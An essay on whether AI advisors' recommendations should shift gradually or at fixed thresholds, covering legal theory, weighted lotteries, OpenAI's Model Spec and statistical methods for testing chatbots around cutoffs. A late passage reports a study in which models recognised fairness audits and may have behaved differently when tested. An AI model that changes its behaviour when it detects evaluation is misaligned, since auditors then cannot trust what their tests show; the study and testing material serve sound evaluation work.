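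The argument for gradual change is strongest for questions whose answers have a natural scale, such as how much to save each month, how large a loan to take or how long to wait before seeing a doctor.

### Predictability, cost and bias

Even if justifications come in degrees, a response may need to meet other requirements besides matching them. Kolber imagines a law against "any criminally culpable act", with punishment in proportion to culpability. This law would fit a simple retributive theory perfectly, but people wouldn't know in advance what it prohibited, and judges would have far too much discretion.

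Less extreme forms of smoothness also have drawbacks. A court can establish that a drug sale took place inside a school zone more cheaply than it can measure the exact distance. Kolber replies that we must weigh this saving against the harm of wrong sentences, and that many retributivists refuse to overpunish anyone knowingly just to save money. A chatbot can do the calculation easily, but the user has to supply the facts. People who would have answered three questions may give up if an advisor asks 20 to produce a finely graded answer.

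Fixed limits also tell people what to expect. If judges can choose any sentence from zero to 20 years, offenders know less about their likely sentence than if the range is five to 15, even when the average is the same. Kolber doubts that narrowing the range matters much, since more accurate sentences may guide people better overall. OpenAI gives predictability more weight in the guidance it writes for its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and that specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts and make the model's behaviour easier to understand.

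A sharp rule is also easier to check. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a tester can find out whether it switches at 620 with two prompts, one at 619 and one at 620. If its answers vary between runs, she would need about 400 runs at each score to reliably distinguish a 45% chance of "apply now" from a 55% chance.

Bias is probably the most serious of these objections. Judges with more discretion have more room for racial bias, so a bumpy rule that restricts them can produce more accurate sentences. Kolber concedes this, because he values smoothness only as a way to reduce errors. But he points out that some smoothing requires no discretion. Many courts give no credit for time spent in home detention before trial. They could deduct one day from the sentence for every ten days of home detention, a fixed formula that is easy to apply and predict.

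The same goes for AI advisors. A published formula that suggests a smaller loan as debts rise is smooth, and anyone can check it. A language model that weighs everything in the prompt may respond just as gradually to debt, but it can also respond to the applicant's religion, as Arcuschin and colleagues found. The objections about predictability and bias apply mainly to gradual recommendations that rely on judgement. They matter most for advice that people must plan around or that an outsider has to audit, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a refund. Someone who asks whether to leave a stable job for a riskier one needs a rule less, and her circumstances are unlikely to fit one.

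### Choices with no halfway option

Kolber calls the standard reply, that the law has to draw some line, "entirely inadequate". Crossing a line need not change the penalty sharply, because a court can set a fine or a prison term at almost any size. If each foot inside the boundary added a day in prison, as he suggests, a sale right beside a school would add nearly three years to the sentence and a sale near the boundary almost nothing.

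He acknowledges that even prison terms have jumps. The difference between no nights in prison and one is much larger than between 999 and 1,000, partly because the first night is more distressing and partly because any time in prison makes it harder to find work. Punishment also has to begin at some minimum level of blame, below which it isn't worthwhile. The state shouldn't jail people for ten minutes for mildly betraying a friend, for example.

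People often ask chatbots about choices with no intermediate options, such as whether to resign or have an operation. A fixed yes-or-no rule for these choices must switch from one answer to the other at some point, but a recommendation usually contains more than a yes or no. In the hospital example, where the threshold was a 10% probability of a serious infection, the chatbot could tell someone at 12% that going is slightly better, that staying at home is reasonable for someone who has company, and which symptoms would settle the question. At 90%, it should tell the person to go to the hospital immediately. The verdict is the same in both cases, but its urgency and the reasons that could outweigh it differ greatly.

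A qualified answer is the form of gradual change that works best for all-or-nothing choices, but a frightened person may find it hard to use at midnight. A chatbot can reduce this problem by giving its recommendation before the qualifications.

Developers can sometimes add intermediate options where a system had only two. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025 with GPT-5, discusses a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display and could be planning a holiday show or building explosives. The older method trained models to refuse dangerous requests, so the main decision was whether to answer. The newer method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, which allows partial help. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

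### Firm lines and persistent users

Gradual change has another weakness in a conversation, because the user can keep changing the request slightly. A user on a diet might ask whether 1,500 calories a day is enough, then 1,450, then 1,400. After 20 steps she is asking about 500, which is dangerously low.

A chatbot that responded gradually to the number itself would become more negative at each step and firmly oppose the plan long before 500 calories. A chatbot that instead compared each request with the last one it accepted, and concluded that cutting another 50 calories can't matter, would be applying the tolerance principle of the sorites paradox. It would end up approving a diet that it would have rejected if she had asked about 500 calories at the start. A firm minimum stops the sequence without requiring the chatbot to show that the last 50-calorie cut made the difference.

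The user can also keep the number the same and give reasons, such as that her doctor has approved the diet or that it will last only a week. Some users who say this are telling the truth. But a chatbot that judges every reason on its merits will sometimes accept a bad one, and a persistent user can try many. If each new argument has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 will succeed. A limit that no argument can change prevents this, but it also blocks users whose reasons are good.

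Kolber's observation that lines need not have dramatic effects is still useful here. The chatbot has to stop giving approval at a fixed point, but the rest of its response can change gradually. It can express growing concern as the number approaches the minimum, and below the minimum it can still explain the risk and help the user find a doctor.

Strict rules can protect honesty as well as safety. For example, OpenAI lets users change a default such as objectivity only by explicit instruction, so that the default doesn't change gradually during a conversation.

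The argument for firm lines applies to advice where a mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm and users have a motive to push for a different answer. It is weak for the loan chatbot, because an applicant gains nothing by arguing it into saying "apply now" if the lender then refuses her.

### Deciding by lottery

Randomizing is another way to respond gradually when the outcome is all or nothing. A hospital can't divide a kidney between two patients, but it can give each of them a chance of getting it. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that many such decisions should involve a lottery.

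Their argument rests on the philosopher John Broome's account of claims. Someone has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it, perhaps because she needs it or has earned it. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", since she at least had a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, it is implausible that a claim only slightly weaker than another deserves no chance.

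Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions. A stronger claim must bring a higher chance, and every claim must bring some chance. Always choosing the person with the strongest claim breaks the second condition, and an equal lottery breaks the first. A lottery meets both if each person's chance is their claim divided by the sum of all claims. If three patients have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their chances of getting the kidney are 45%, 40% and 15%. A small change in one claim changes these chances only slightly, so the lottery is smooth even though only one person gets the kidney.

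Supporters of gradual change also point to uncertainty. An algorithm usually has to predict the strength of a person's claim from a few recorded facts, and people with the same recorded facts can differ. In one census dataset that researchers often use to test income predictions, 95% of people share their recorded features with both high earners and low earners. Always choosing the highest predicted score therefore treats the prediction as more certain than it is.

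The problem grows when many organisations use the same algorithm. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same hiring vendor. If five employers rank applicants with one model and use the same cutoff, all five will reject a candidate who falls just below it. If the employers instead decided independently, each giving her a 20% chance, all five would reject her only about a third of the time.

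Little of this carries over to ordinary advice. The claims Broome discusses are comparative, and they conflict because there isn't enough for everybody. When the loan chatbot tells one borrower to apply, it takes nothing from the next one. Each borrower wants the advice that is best for her, and choosing it at random makes it worse. If the chatbot gives a 60% probability that she should apply, always telling her to apply will be right 60% of the time. Telling her to apply 60% of the time and to wait 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time.

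The worry about repeated mistakes applies better to AI advice. Suppose several popular chatbots underestimate self-employed borrowers' chances of getting a loan and tell them all to wait. The same people then get bad advice wherever they ask, and because none of them applies, nobody discovers that lenders would have accepted them. Random advice would send some of them to a lender and expose the mistake. But they asked for advice and didn't agree to take part in an experiment. The chatbot could instead tell them that it has little evidence about borrowers like them, and some would then choose to apply.

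A chatbot user who gets a random recommendation can ask again, unlike a patient who loses a kidney lottery. She will also probably expect reasons. An honest explanation would be that the two options are nearly equal and a random draw favoured one. Once she knows they are nearly equal, she can choose for herself or toss a coin.

Lotteries make more sense when advice also distributes something scarce. If a health chatbot directs patients to a clinic with ten free appointments, telling one patient to go may leave another without an appointment. The clinic could reasonably use a weighted lottery among patients with similar needs if it draws only once and tells them how it chose.

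### Rules and judgement in OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines firm limits with judgement. In the October 2026 version, most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and firm limits apply only where people need protection (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants its models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) allows the model to raise consequences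 that a user has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This suggests that in a close case the model should explain how close it is and leave the choice to her. In March, OpenAI said that the Spec's examples often involve hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

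## How to test an advisor around a threshold

Whether advice ought to change gradually or abruptly, a tester first has to measure how it does change. The basic method is a sweep, which varies one fact in small steps and repeats every prompt many times. For the loan chatbot, a sweep could go like this:

1. Write a realistic request from the applicant who earns $52,000 and wants to borrow $15,000. Vary only her credit score and keep every other word the same.
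2. Try a few widely spaced scores, such as 560, 600, 640 and 680, to find roughly where the recommendation changes. Then choose closely spaced scores in that range, such as every second score from 600 to 640.
3. Send each of these 21 prompts 50 times, in a new conversation each time, with the settings that real users get.
4. Record the share of answers that recommend "apply now". Count refusals and unclear answers separately.
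5. Repeat the whole sweep with a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line, and with several casual versions of the request that should get the same advice.

The rough search in step 2 saves many runs, because scores far from the threshold add little information about where it is. *ALINE* (2025) describes a system that learns which measurement to make next. When the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope of a response curve, the system concentrated its trials near the estimated threshold.

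Each share is only an estimate. If the true chance of "apply now" is p, the share from 50 runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which is about 7 percentage points at p = 0.5. A chatbot that recommends "apply now" half the time could easily do so in 44% of runs in one test and 56% in the next. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

### Fitting a curve

Fitting one curve to all 21 shares gives a much more precise result than looking at any of them alone. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

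p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)),

where x is the credit score, m is now the threshold (not the margin), and a larger s makes the change more gradual. Software finds the m and s that would make the recorded answers most probable. The curve is steepest at m, where its slope is 1/(4s), and it rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4s points.

Suppose a new version of the loan chatbot has m = 620 and s = 5. Its chance of recommending "apply now" rises from 10% to 90% between credit scores of 609 and 631, a span of 22 points. At its steepest, the chance rises by 5 percentage points per point of score. The earlier version that drew its answers at random had s = 10, so the same rise took 44 points.

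| Credit score | Chance of "apply now" | Standard error with 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 2 points |
| 610 | 12% | 5 points |
| 615 | 27% | 6 points |
| 620 | 50% | 7 points |
| 625 | 73% | 6 points |
| 630 | 88% | 5 points |
| 640 | 98% | 2 points |

The full sweep has 1,050 answers, enough to estimate m with a standard error of about half a point and s with a standard error of about 0.3.

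Some chatbots occasionally give the wrong answer even in clear cases, for example because they misread a number. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* gives the standard correction, γ + (1 − γ − κ)F(x), where F is the original curve. For the loan chatbot, γ is the share of "apply now" answers at very low scores, and κ is the share of "wait" answers at very high ones. If a tester leaves out γ and κ, a few odd answers at 560 or 700 can make the fitted curve too gradual. Estimating them takes extra runs at scores far from the threshold.

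Plotting the shares before trusting the fit is also worthwhile, because the software will produce an m and an s even for an erratic curve.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose casual wording moves the advisor's threshold from 620 to 623, so the chance that it tells an applicant at 620 to "apply now" falls from 50% to 35%. A formal run and a casual run then disagree half the time, but so do two formal runs. Subtracting this noise floor gives a flip rate of zero, even though the casual wording lowered the applicant's chance of being told to apply by 15 percentage points.

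Averaging the noise floors of the two wordings helps only a little. If the chances of "apply now" under the two wordings are p and q, subtracting this average from the flip rate leaves exactly (p − q)², so a difference of 15 percentage points appears as an excess flip rate of about 2 points. Subtraction works better when the chatbot always gives its more probable answer, because the noise floor is then close to zero.

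If a chatbot's answers vary randomly, fitting a curve to its answers for each wording and comparing the thresholds works better. The difference between two thresholds has a standard error of about 0.6 points here, so a shift of 3 points is easy to detect. The sweep with the extra blank line shows how far a meaningless edit can move the threshold. If such edits move it by up to 1 point in either direction, a 3-point shift from casual wording probably matters, but a 1-point shift may not.

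Each wording needs its own curve, because averaging sharp steps at different scores would produce a misleadingly smooth curve. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used separate curves when testing whether models could detect faint patterns in images. For each prompt and pattern type, it defined the threshold as the contrast at which the model reported seeing the pattern half the time.

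### Reversals and steep stretches

A reversal, or violation of monotonicity, occurs when a better score lowers the chance of "apply now". *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) uses a similar measure for programs that judge how well a source supports a claim. Each test pairs a claim that fits the evidence with a version that overstates the evidence. A violation occurs when the program rates the overstated claim as at least as well supported as the accurate one, so ties count as violations. The paper also reports the average gap in support between the two claims, because this gap can grow even while both claims in many pairs still get the same label.

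The loan chatbot needs a different rule for ties, because two borrowers far below the threshold should both wait. A tie is a failure only when the two borrowers should get different advice.

Some reversals occur by chance. With 50 runs at each score, 619 will get more "apply now" answers than 621 about one time in seven, even though the new chatbot's true chance of giving that answer is 10 percentage points higher at 621. Comparing 615 with 625 almost eliminates these chance reversals.

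To check a Lipschitz bound, a tester can divide the change in probability between two cases by the distance between them, and find the largest ratio. With the earlier distance of 0.005 per point of credit score, the new chatbot's steepest slope gives a ratio of 10. But near the threshold, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and scores two points apart have a distance of only 0.01. Sampling error alone can change the ratio by 10 or more, so the largest of 20 such ratios will nearly always be too high. Scores further apart give a more reliable estimate. For 615 and 625, the true ratio is 9.2 and the estimate has a standard error of about 1.8. The slope of the fitted curve is even more reliable.

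A sweep can show that a chatbot breaks a bound, but it can't prove that the chatbot always meets the bound, because the advice may change more sharply among untested cases.

### Jumps that a rule requires

Regression discontinuity is a method for estimating the jump at a known cutoff. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) writes the jump at a cutoff c as

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x],

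which is the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average outcome just below it. For the chatbot, the outcome Y is 1 for "apply now" and 0 for "wait". The tester fits one line to the shares below the cutoff and another to those above it, extends both to the cutoff and measures the gap between them. If the curve has no jump and is nearly straight on each side, the lines should meet.

A bend in the curve can create a false jump. The new chatbot's curve has no real jump, but straight lines fitted to the sweep's ten scores on each side of 620 would be about 26 percentage points apart at the cutoff. With only the nearest five scores on each side, the false jump shrinks to about 8 points, but the standard error rises from about 6 points to 10. More runs close to 620 reduce both problems.

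*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) used this method on language models. A model's vocabulary contains a fixed number of word fragments, so a fragment ranked just inside the limit gets its own token and one just outside doesn't. According to the paper, the cutoff must be set in advance and must not depend on the outcome. If everything else changes smoothly across the cutoff, any jump in the outcome there is caused by the cutoff.

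A sweep meets this condition easily, because the tester chooses every score and keeps the other facts fixed. Records of real people are less reliable. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) found unusually many defendants recorded as earning exactly 400 Australian dollars a week, the income limit for legal aid, and could not rule out that the rounding was related to decisions about aid. A tester who used real carers' conversations would have a similar problem, because carers have a reason to keep their earnings just below £204.

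When there are more than two answers, numbering and averaging them can hide a jump. Suppose "wait" is 1, "see an adviser" is 2 and "apply now" is 3. If everyone below a cutoff hears "see an adviser", while those above it hear "wait" or "apply now" equally often, the average is 2 on both sides. *Causal Inference for Qualitative Outcomes* (2025) instead uses a "probability of shift at the cutoff". For the chatbot, the tester can measure how the probability of each answer changes at the cutoff.

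The size of a jump in the advice doesn't show whether the jump is justified, but the tester can check by changing the rule and keeping the person the same. For the carer offered an extra £12 shift, the right advice changes at current earnings of £192 when the limit is £204. If the prompt gives an imaginary limit of £210, the advice should change at £198 instead. If it still changes at £192, the chatbot is ignoring the stated limit. A change at £184 under the real limit would suggest that the chatbot is still using last year's limit of £196.

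A tester can run the same test on the loan chatbot with two imaginary lenders, one that refuses everyone with a score below 620 and one that has no minimum score. A large jump at 620 is correct for the first lender. If the chatbot's answer also jumps by 30 percentage points at 620 for the second, the lender's rules don't explain the jump. The chatbot may have learned the 620 threshold from old mortgage advice.

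### Errors in the facts themselves

People who ask for advice may round their income or misremember it. *FedIncome* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee, 2026) works out which loan decisions such errors could change under a rule that approves a loan if the debt-to-income ratio, 100d/y, is no higher than some limit. Here d is the borrower's monthly debt payments and y is her monthly income.

Suppose two figures for the same borrower's income differ by at most ε, and neither is below y_min. The ratios calculated from them differ by 100d times the gap between the incomes, divided by the product of the incomes. This is at most

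100dε/y_min².

The decision can therefore change only if the borrower's ratio is within this distance of the limit. Across all applicants, the chance that the two figures lead to different decisions is at most the chance that the ratio is in this band plus the chance that the figures differ by more than ε.

Suppose a borrower reports an income of $6,000 a month that could be wrong by $300 either way, so y_min is $5,700, and the lender's limit on the debt-to-income ratio is 50%. If she owes $2,900 a month, her ratio is 48.3% and the band extends 2.7 points on each side of the limit, so she is inside it. If she really earns $5,700, her ratio is 50.9% and the lender should refuse. If she owes $2,700 a month, her ratio is 45% and the band extends 2.5 points on each side, so she is outside it and an income error of up to $300 could not change the decision.

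The bound is useful only if y_min is realistic for the borrower. With a single minimum of $2,000 for all applicants, the band for the borrower who owes $2,900 would extend almost 22 points each way. It is better to calculate the bound for each person from a y_min that is realistic for them. For borrowers inside the band, the chatbot should ask for a payslip or explain that the answer depends on the exact income. If its recommendation changes for someone well outside the band, errors of this size can't be the reason.

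Amed and colleagues also replaced reported incomes with a model's estimates for past loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. The share of loans that met the rule rose from 79.6% to 83.2% where LendingClub had checked the source of the borrower's income but not the amount, and from 77.8% to 83.8% where it had checked neither. The number of changed decisions could be larger than these increases, because new approvals and new refusals partly cancel out. The borrowers' true incomes were unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which decisions were better.

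### Testing without a correct answer

Many of these checks compare the advisor's answers with each other, so they don't need a list of correct answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Three researchers proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). For example, a tester may not know the square of a long number but knows that the number and its negative should have the same square.

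Formally, a metamorphic relation has the form

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If two inputs to a program are related in a certain way, their outputs should be related in a corresponding way. The tester changes one input to make a second, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if the outputs break the expected relation. The tester can use a single relation to check any number of cases.

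Doubling both a borrower's income and her debt payments leaves her debt-to-income ratio the same, so the chatbot should give the same answer about whether she meets a lender's ratio limit. Raising both a carer's earnings and the earnings limit by £10 should not change the advice about her £12 shift.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from 44 papers. Many require the output to stay the same, for instance when the input is paraphrased. Others specify the direction in which the output should change. For example, adding emphatic adverbs to a review should make a model rate its sentiment as stronger. Cho and colleagues tried 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models, in about 561,000 test runs. On average, the outputs broke the relation in 18% of tests.

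The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. In some of the others, a paraphrase or a misspelling had changed the meaning of the text, so the output should have changed. Sometimes two different outputs were both acceptable. The program that judged whether two texts meant the same thing could also be wrong. If 62% is typical of all the failures, about 11% of the tests revealed a real fault.

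Cho and colleagues did not find that random variation was a major concern in their tasks. Near a threshold, however, it can cause many more false alarms, so testers need to run each version of a close case many times. The relation being tested may also be wrong, for example if a tester assumes that more income always helps. Testers should read a sample of the failures before reporting a failure rate.

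The tests should also include changes that ought to alter the advice, because otherwise a chatbot that tells everyone to apply would pass.

### Two studies of response curves

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied whether the gap between two answers' logits measures how strong the evidence is. In one task, they showed models two circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger. The difference in size ranged from obvious to none. The same image always produced the same logits, so the researchers shifted the circles slightly to get a range of responses at each size difference.

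Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, became steadily more likely to answer "below" as the lower circle grew, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger than the upper one's before the model chose it half the time. When the circles were the same size, it chose the lower one only about 12.5% of the time.

The logit gap rose steadily with the difference in size. Among images of similar difficulty, answers with a larger gap were also more likely to be right. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave broadly similar results on the simple visual tasks they completed. A tester can therefore get information from one reading of the logits that would otherwise take many runs. The evidence is weaker for complicated questions. When the models had to count or find objects in blurred scenes, answers with a larger gap were still right more often, but the results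 did not show the full pattern that the researchers' theory predicts.

Qwen also had to say which of two cities had more people, which is closer to an ordinary text question. Over 50,000 pairs, it was right only 61.8% of the time and favoured the city listed first. The second city needed about 1.7 times the population of the first to have an even chance of being chosen. A tester should therefore present the options in both orders, because this preference could otherwise make a threshold appear to be in the wrong place.

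In another experiment, Qwen judged which of two patches had more contrast and was told to withhold its answer if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it gave were right, compared with 92.2% when it had to answer every time. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal because the answers it gave were mostly those with the largest logit gaps. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so although the model ranked its answers well by confidence, it set its threshold for answering much too high for a 60% rule.

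Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, studied how six models and 100 people turned perceived risk into decisions. The tasks were flying a simulated drone, judging the urgency of patients and dividing money between investments. In each task, participants rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed their decisions on a five-step scale from cautious to risky. The fitted curves had the form

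log(P(Y ≤ k)/P(Y > k)) = θ_k − βx,

where Y is the decision, x is the perceived risk divided by 100, and k is one of the first four steps. The slope β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived risk. The researchers measured general caution separately, as the average height of the curve across all levels of risk.

Five of the six models had the same order of caution in all three tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most cautious of the five and GPT-5.2 the least. The sixth, Grok 4, took the most risk of all six in the drone task but was the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task correlated at only 0.33 with the order in the others, which could easily be chance. The order of the slopes changed between tasks, so a tester can't assume that a model responds as sharply in medicine as it does in finance.

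Some models also varied much more than others across repeated runs. In the patient task, Sonnet 4.5 always made the same decision at similar levels of perceived risk, while Grok 4 made its most common decision only 66% of the time.

These curves start from the model's own rating of the risk. A model that badly misjudges how ill patients are could therefore look perfectly consistent. In the drone task, the rating came after the flight, so how the flight went may have influenced it. A test of advice should vary the facts themselves and can record the model's risk rating as an extra measure.

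### What a sweep can miss

At temperature zero, a model usually gives its more probable answer every time. All the shares are then close to 0% or 100%, and the fitted s is close to zero, whether the underlying chance of "apply now" rises from 1% to 99% or only from 49% to 51%. If the logits are available, the tester can use them to distinguish these cases. With a model that reasons in writing, the tester has to read the logits before the reasoning states the answer. Kumaran and colleagues did this by cutting off Gemini's reasoning at 90% of its length.

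A sweep of one fact finds the threshold for only one kind of applicant, and different savings or debts could move it. Repeating the sweep for each combination of three savings levels and three debt levels takes 9,450 runs, but these will often be more useful than finer steps in the credit score. The combinations should be plausible, because a score of 800 makes little sense for someone who missed four payments last year.

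Testers can also look for close cases directly. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which its two most probable answers are equally likely. It measures a prompt's distance from this boundary as the squared difference between the log-probabilities of those two answers. Because listing every possible answer is impossible, the paper samples a limited number of them and proves bounds on the resulting error.

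If the loan chatbot can answer only "apply now" or "wait", this measure is the square of its margin. It works less well for free text, where "Apply now" and "You should apply now" might be equally likely even when the advice is not in doubt. A tester should therefore group the answers by recommendation first.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applications, loans and emergency patients, and used names chosen to suggest different races and genders. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

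In one set of requests, the models had to rank four copies of the same profile under names that suggested different races. They ranked all four as equal every time. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models chose "fairness test" from a list every time and gave that explanation in their own words 89% of the time. When the profiles also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison, only 2% of the answers in their own words mentioned a fairness or bias test. The models still chose "fairness test" from the list 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar requests with no racial comparison, so seeing it on the list probably suggested it to them.

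Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the models ranked the copies equally because the profiles were identical or because the models recognised a test, since every set of identical profiles was also recognisable as a test. When otherwise identical profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models also ranked them equally and described the requests as bias tests just as often.

In a sweep, each conversation contains only one version of the case, so the model can't compare versions. A bare list of facts followed by "answer A or B" may still look like a test, so it is safer to write the prompt as a real user would.

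Vohra and Ravikiran also show how the design of a test can create false differences. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest racial difference, although the gap between the two effects was within the margin of error. In a check on rewording, Black applicants seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower, but only because their names appeared on different applications. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. A sweep should therefore test every wording at the same credit scores, with the same number of runs at each score.

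They tested their method by adding artificial differences to the patient rankings. When the added difference was 0.50, the estimate was 0.48. When it was 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. A tester of the loan chatbot could similarly instruct it to require 5 extra points of credit score from people who write casually, then check that the fitted thresholds differ by about 5. If they don't, either the chatbot didn't follow the instruction or the test could miss a real difference of that size.

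## What language models do as the facts change

Early experiments suggested that a language model might not have a single clear threshold. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a prompt with 128 examples, each a pair of numbers with one of two labels, and asked for the label of a new pair. A straight line separated the pairs with one label from those with the other, so the correct rule was simple. They repeated the question for 2,500 points on a grid to map where each model's answer changed.

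Older machine learning methods, such as support vector machines, divided the grid with one smooth boundary, but the language models, including GPT-4o, produced scattered patches. A small change in one number could flip the label, and another small change could flip it back. More examples in the prompt made the models more accurate but did not remove the patches, and larger models did not have smoother boundaries. When the researchers stored a Llama model's weights less precisely, its answers changed mostly where the two labels were about equally likely.

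Later work found much tidier boundaries for facts with a familiar meaning. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B with 50 versions of the prompt and a higher randomness setting, and its predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the boundary.

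The two studies do not show how much models improved between 2024 and 2025, because their tasks were too different. Zhao and colleagues' numbers had no meaning outside the prompt, so the models had to work out the rule from the examples. In the other study, Llama 3.3 could rely on what it had learned in training about education and pay. A lender that shows a chatbot 100 past decisions and asks it to continue in the same way is giving it a task closer to Zhao and colleagues', and should check for scattered patches even if the chatbot handles ordinary questions about credit smoothly.

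### Asking a model where its threshold is

When a chatbot tells a borrower to wait, she may ask what credit score she would need. Mayne and colleagues tested whether models can answer this kind of question about their own predictions. They asked each model to edit the facts of a case so that its prediction would change, then gave it the new facts in a fresh conversation. The models predicted people's income, whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease.

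By default, the models suggested changes that were much too large. On the income task, an average of 97% of the suggested changes across models flipped the prediction. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but it overshot the nearest successful change by 16% to 50% of the full range of cases, depending on the task. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, its answer in 46% of cases was the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

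When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, only 36% of these suggestions flipped the prediction. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found the smallest successful change 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. If the loan chatbot made the same errors, it might tell a borrower with a score of 600 that she needs 800, or that 605 would be enough, when its own recommendation changes at 620.

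An unstable threshold does not explain these failures, since 91% of the suggestions from Llama 3.3 that had failed on the income task failed under all 50 versions of the prompt. Wording the request for a counterfactual in twenty different ways didn't help the model on the house-price task, and models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

A tester who wants to know a model's threshold should therefore find it by varying the facts, not by asking the model. This weakness often matters less to someone who only wants advice. A borrower, for example, needs to know the lender's threshold, which the chatbot may be able to look up. But if a company uses the model to screen applications, an applicant who asks it what to change could spend months on an improvement that makes no difference, or give up because the target seems impossible.

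### Mortgage approvals by credit score

Gemma 3's mortgage approvals are closer to what we would want, rising steadily with the credit score from about 600. Tripathy and Buckmann used 1,500 pairs of applications, with the credit score in one of 20 bands, and Gemma approved only 27% of the applications. That low rate is probably reasonable, because they drew incomes at random from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. An applicant in the middle of both ranges earned $95,000 and wanted $600,000, more than six times their income. Many applicants were probably poor risks whatever their credit score, and approving most of those with good scores would have meant ignoring the size of the loan.

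The researchers also asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead of an approval or denial. The average rating rose with the credit score too, so the steady response did not depend on the yes-or-no format.

### Results on either side of 0.05

Models can also treat two nearly identical facts as completely different when a well-known convention separates them. A p-value measures how surprising a study's results would be if there were no real effect, and lower values are stronger evidence of an effect. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. People often treat results just below 0.05 as much stronger evidence than results just above it, although the difference is tiny. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether language models make the same mistake, which statisticians call dichotomania.

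In one question, 52% of patients recovered with Drug A and 44% with Drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with Drug A. The prompt included the p-value for the difference and noted the absence of earlier studies. With no prior reason to favour either drug, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2. That is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051, so the answer should be Drug A in both cases.

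The researchers asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the question in August and September 2024, with 100 runs at each of ten p-values. All the OpenAI and Google models changed their answers at 0.05, as did most of Anthropic's. When GPT-4o explained its answers, it described 0.049 as evidence of a difference between the drugs and 0.051 as insufficient evidence. Only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Anthropic model in the test, did well, but its answers also began to change sharply at 0.05 when the prompt included advice about interpreting p-values.

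That advice came from the American Statistical Association, which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. McShane and colleagues expected the advice to help, but it didn't and may have made the problem worse. They suggest that the models could have given thresholds more weight because the prompt mentioned them. If so, telling the loan chatbot not to treat 620 as special could make 620 matter more, so a developer who adds such an instruction should test its effect.

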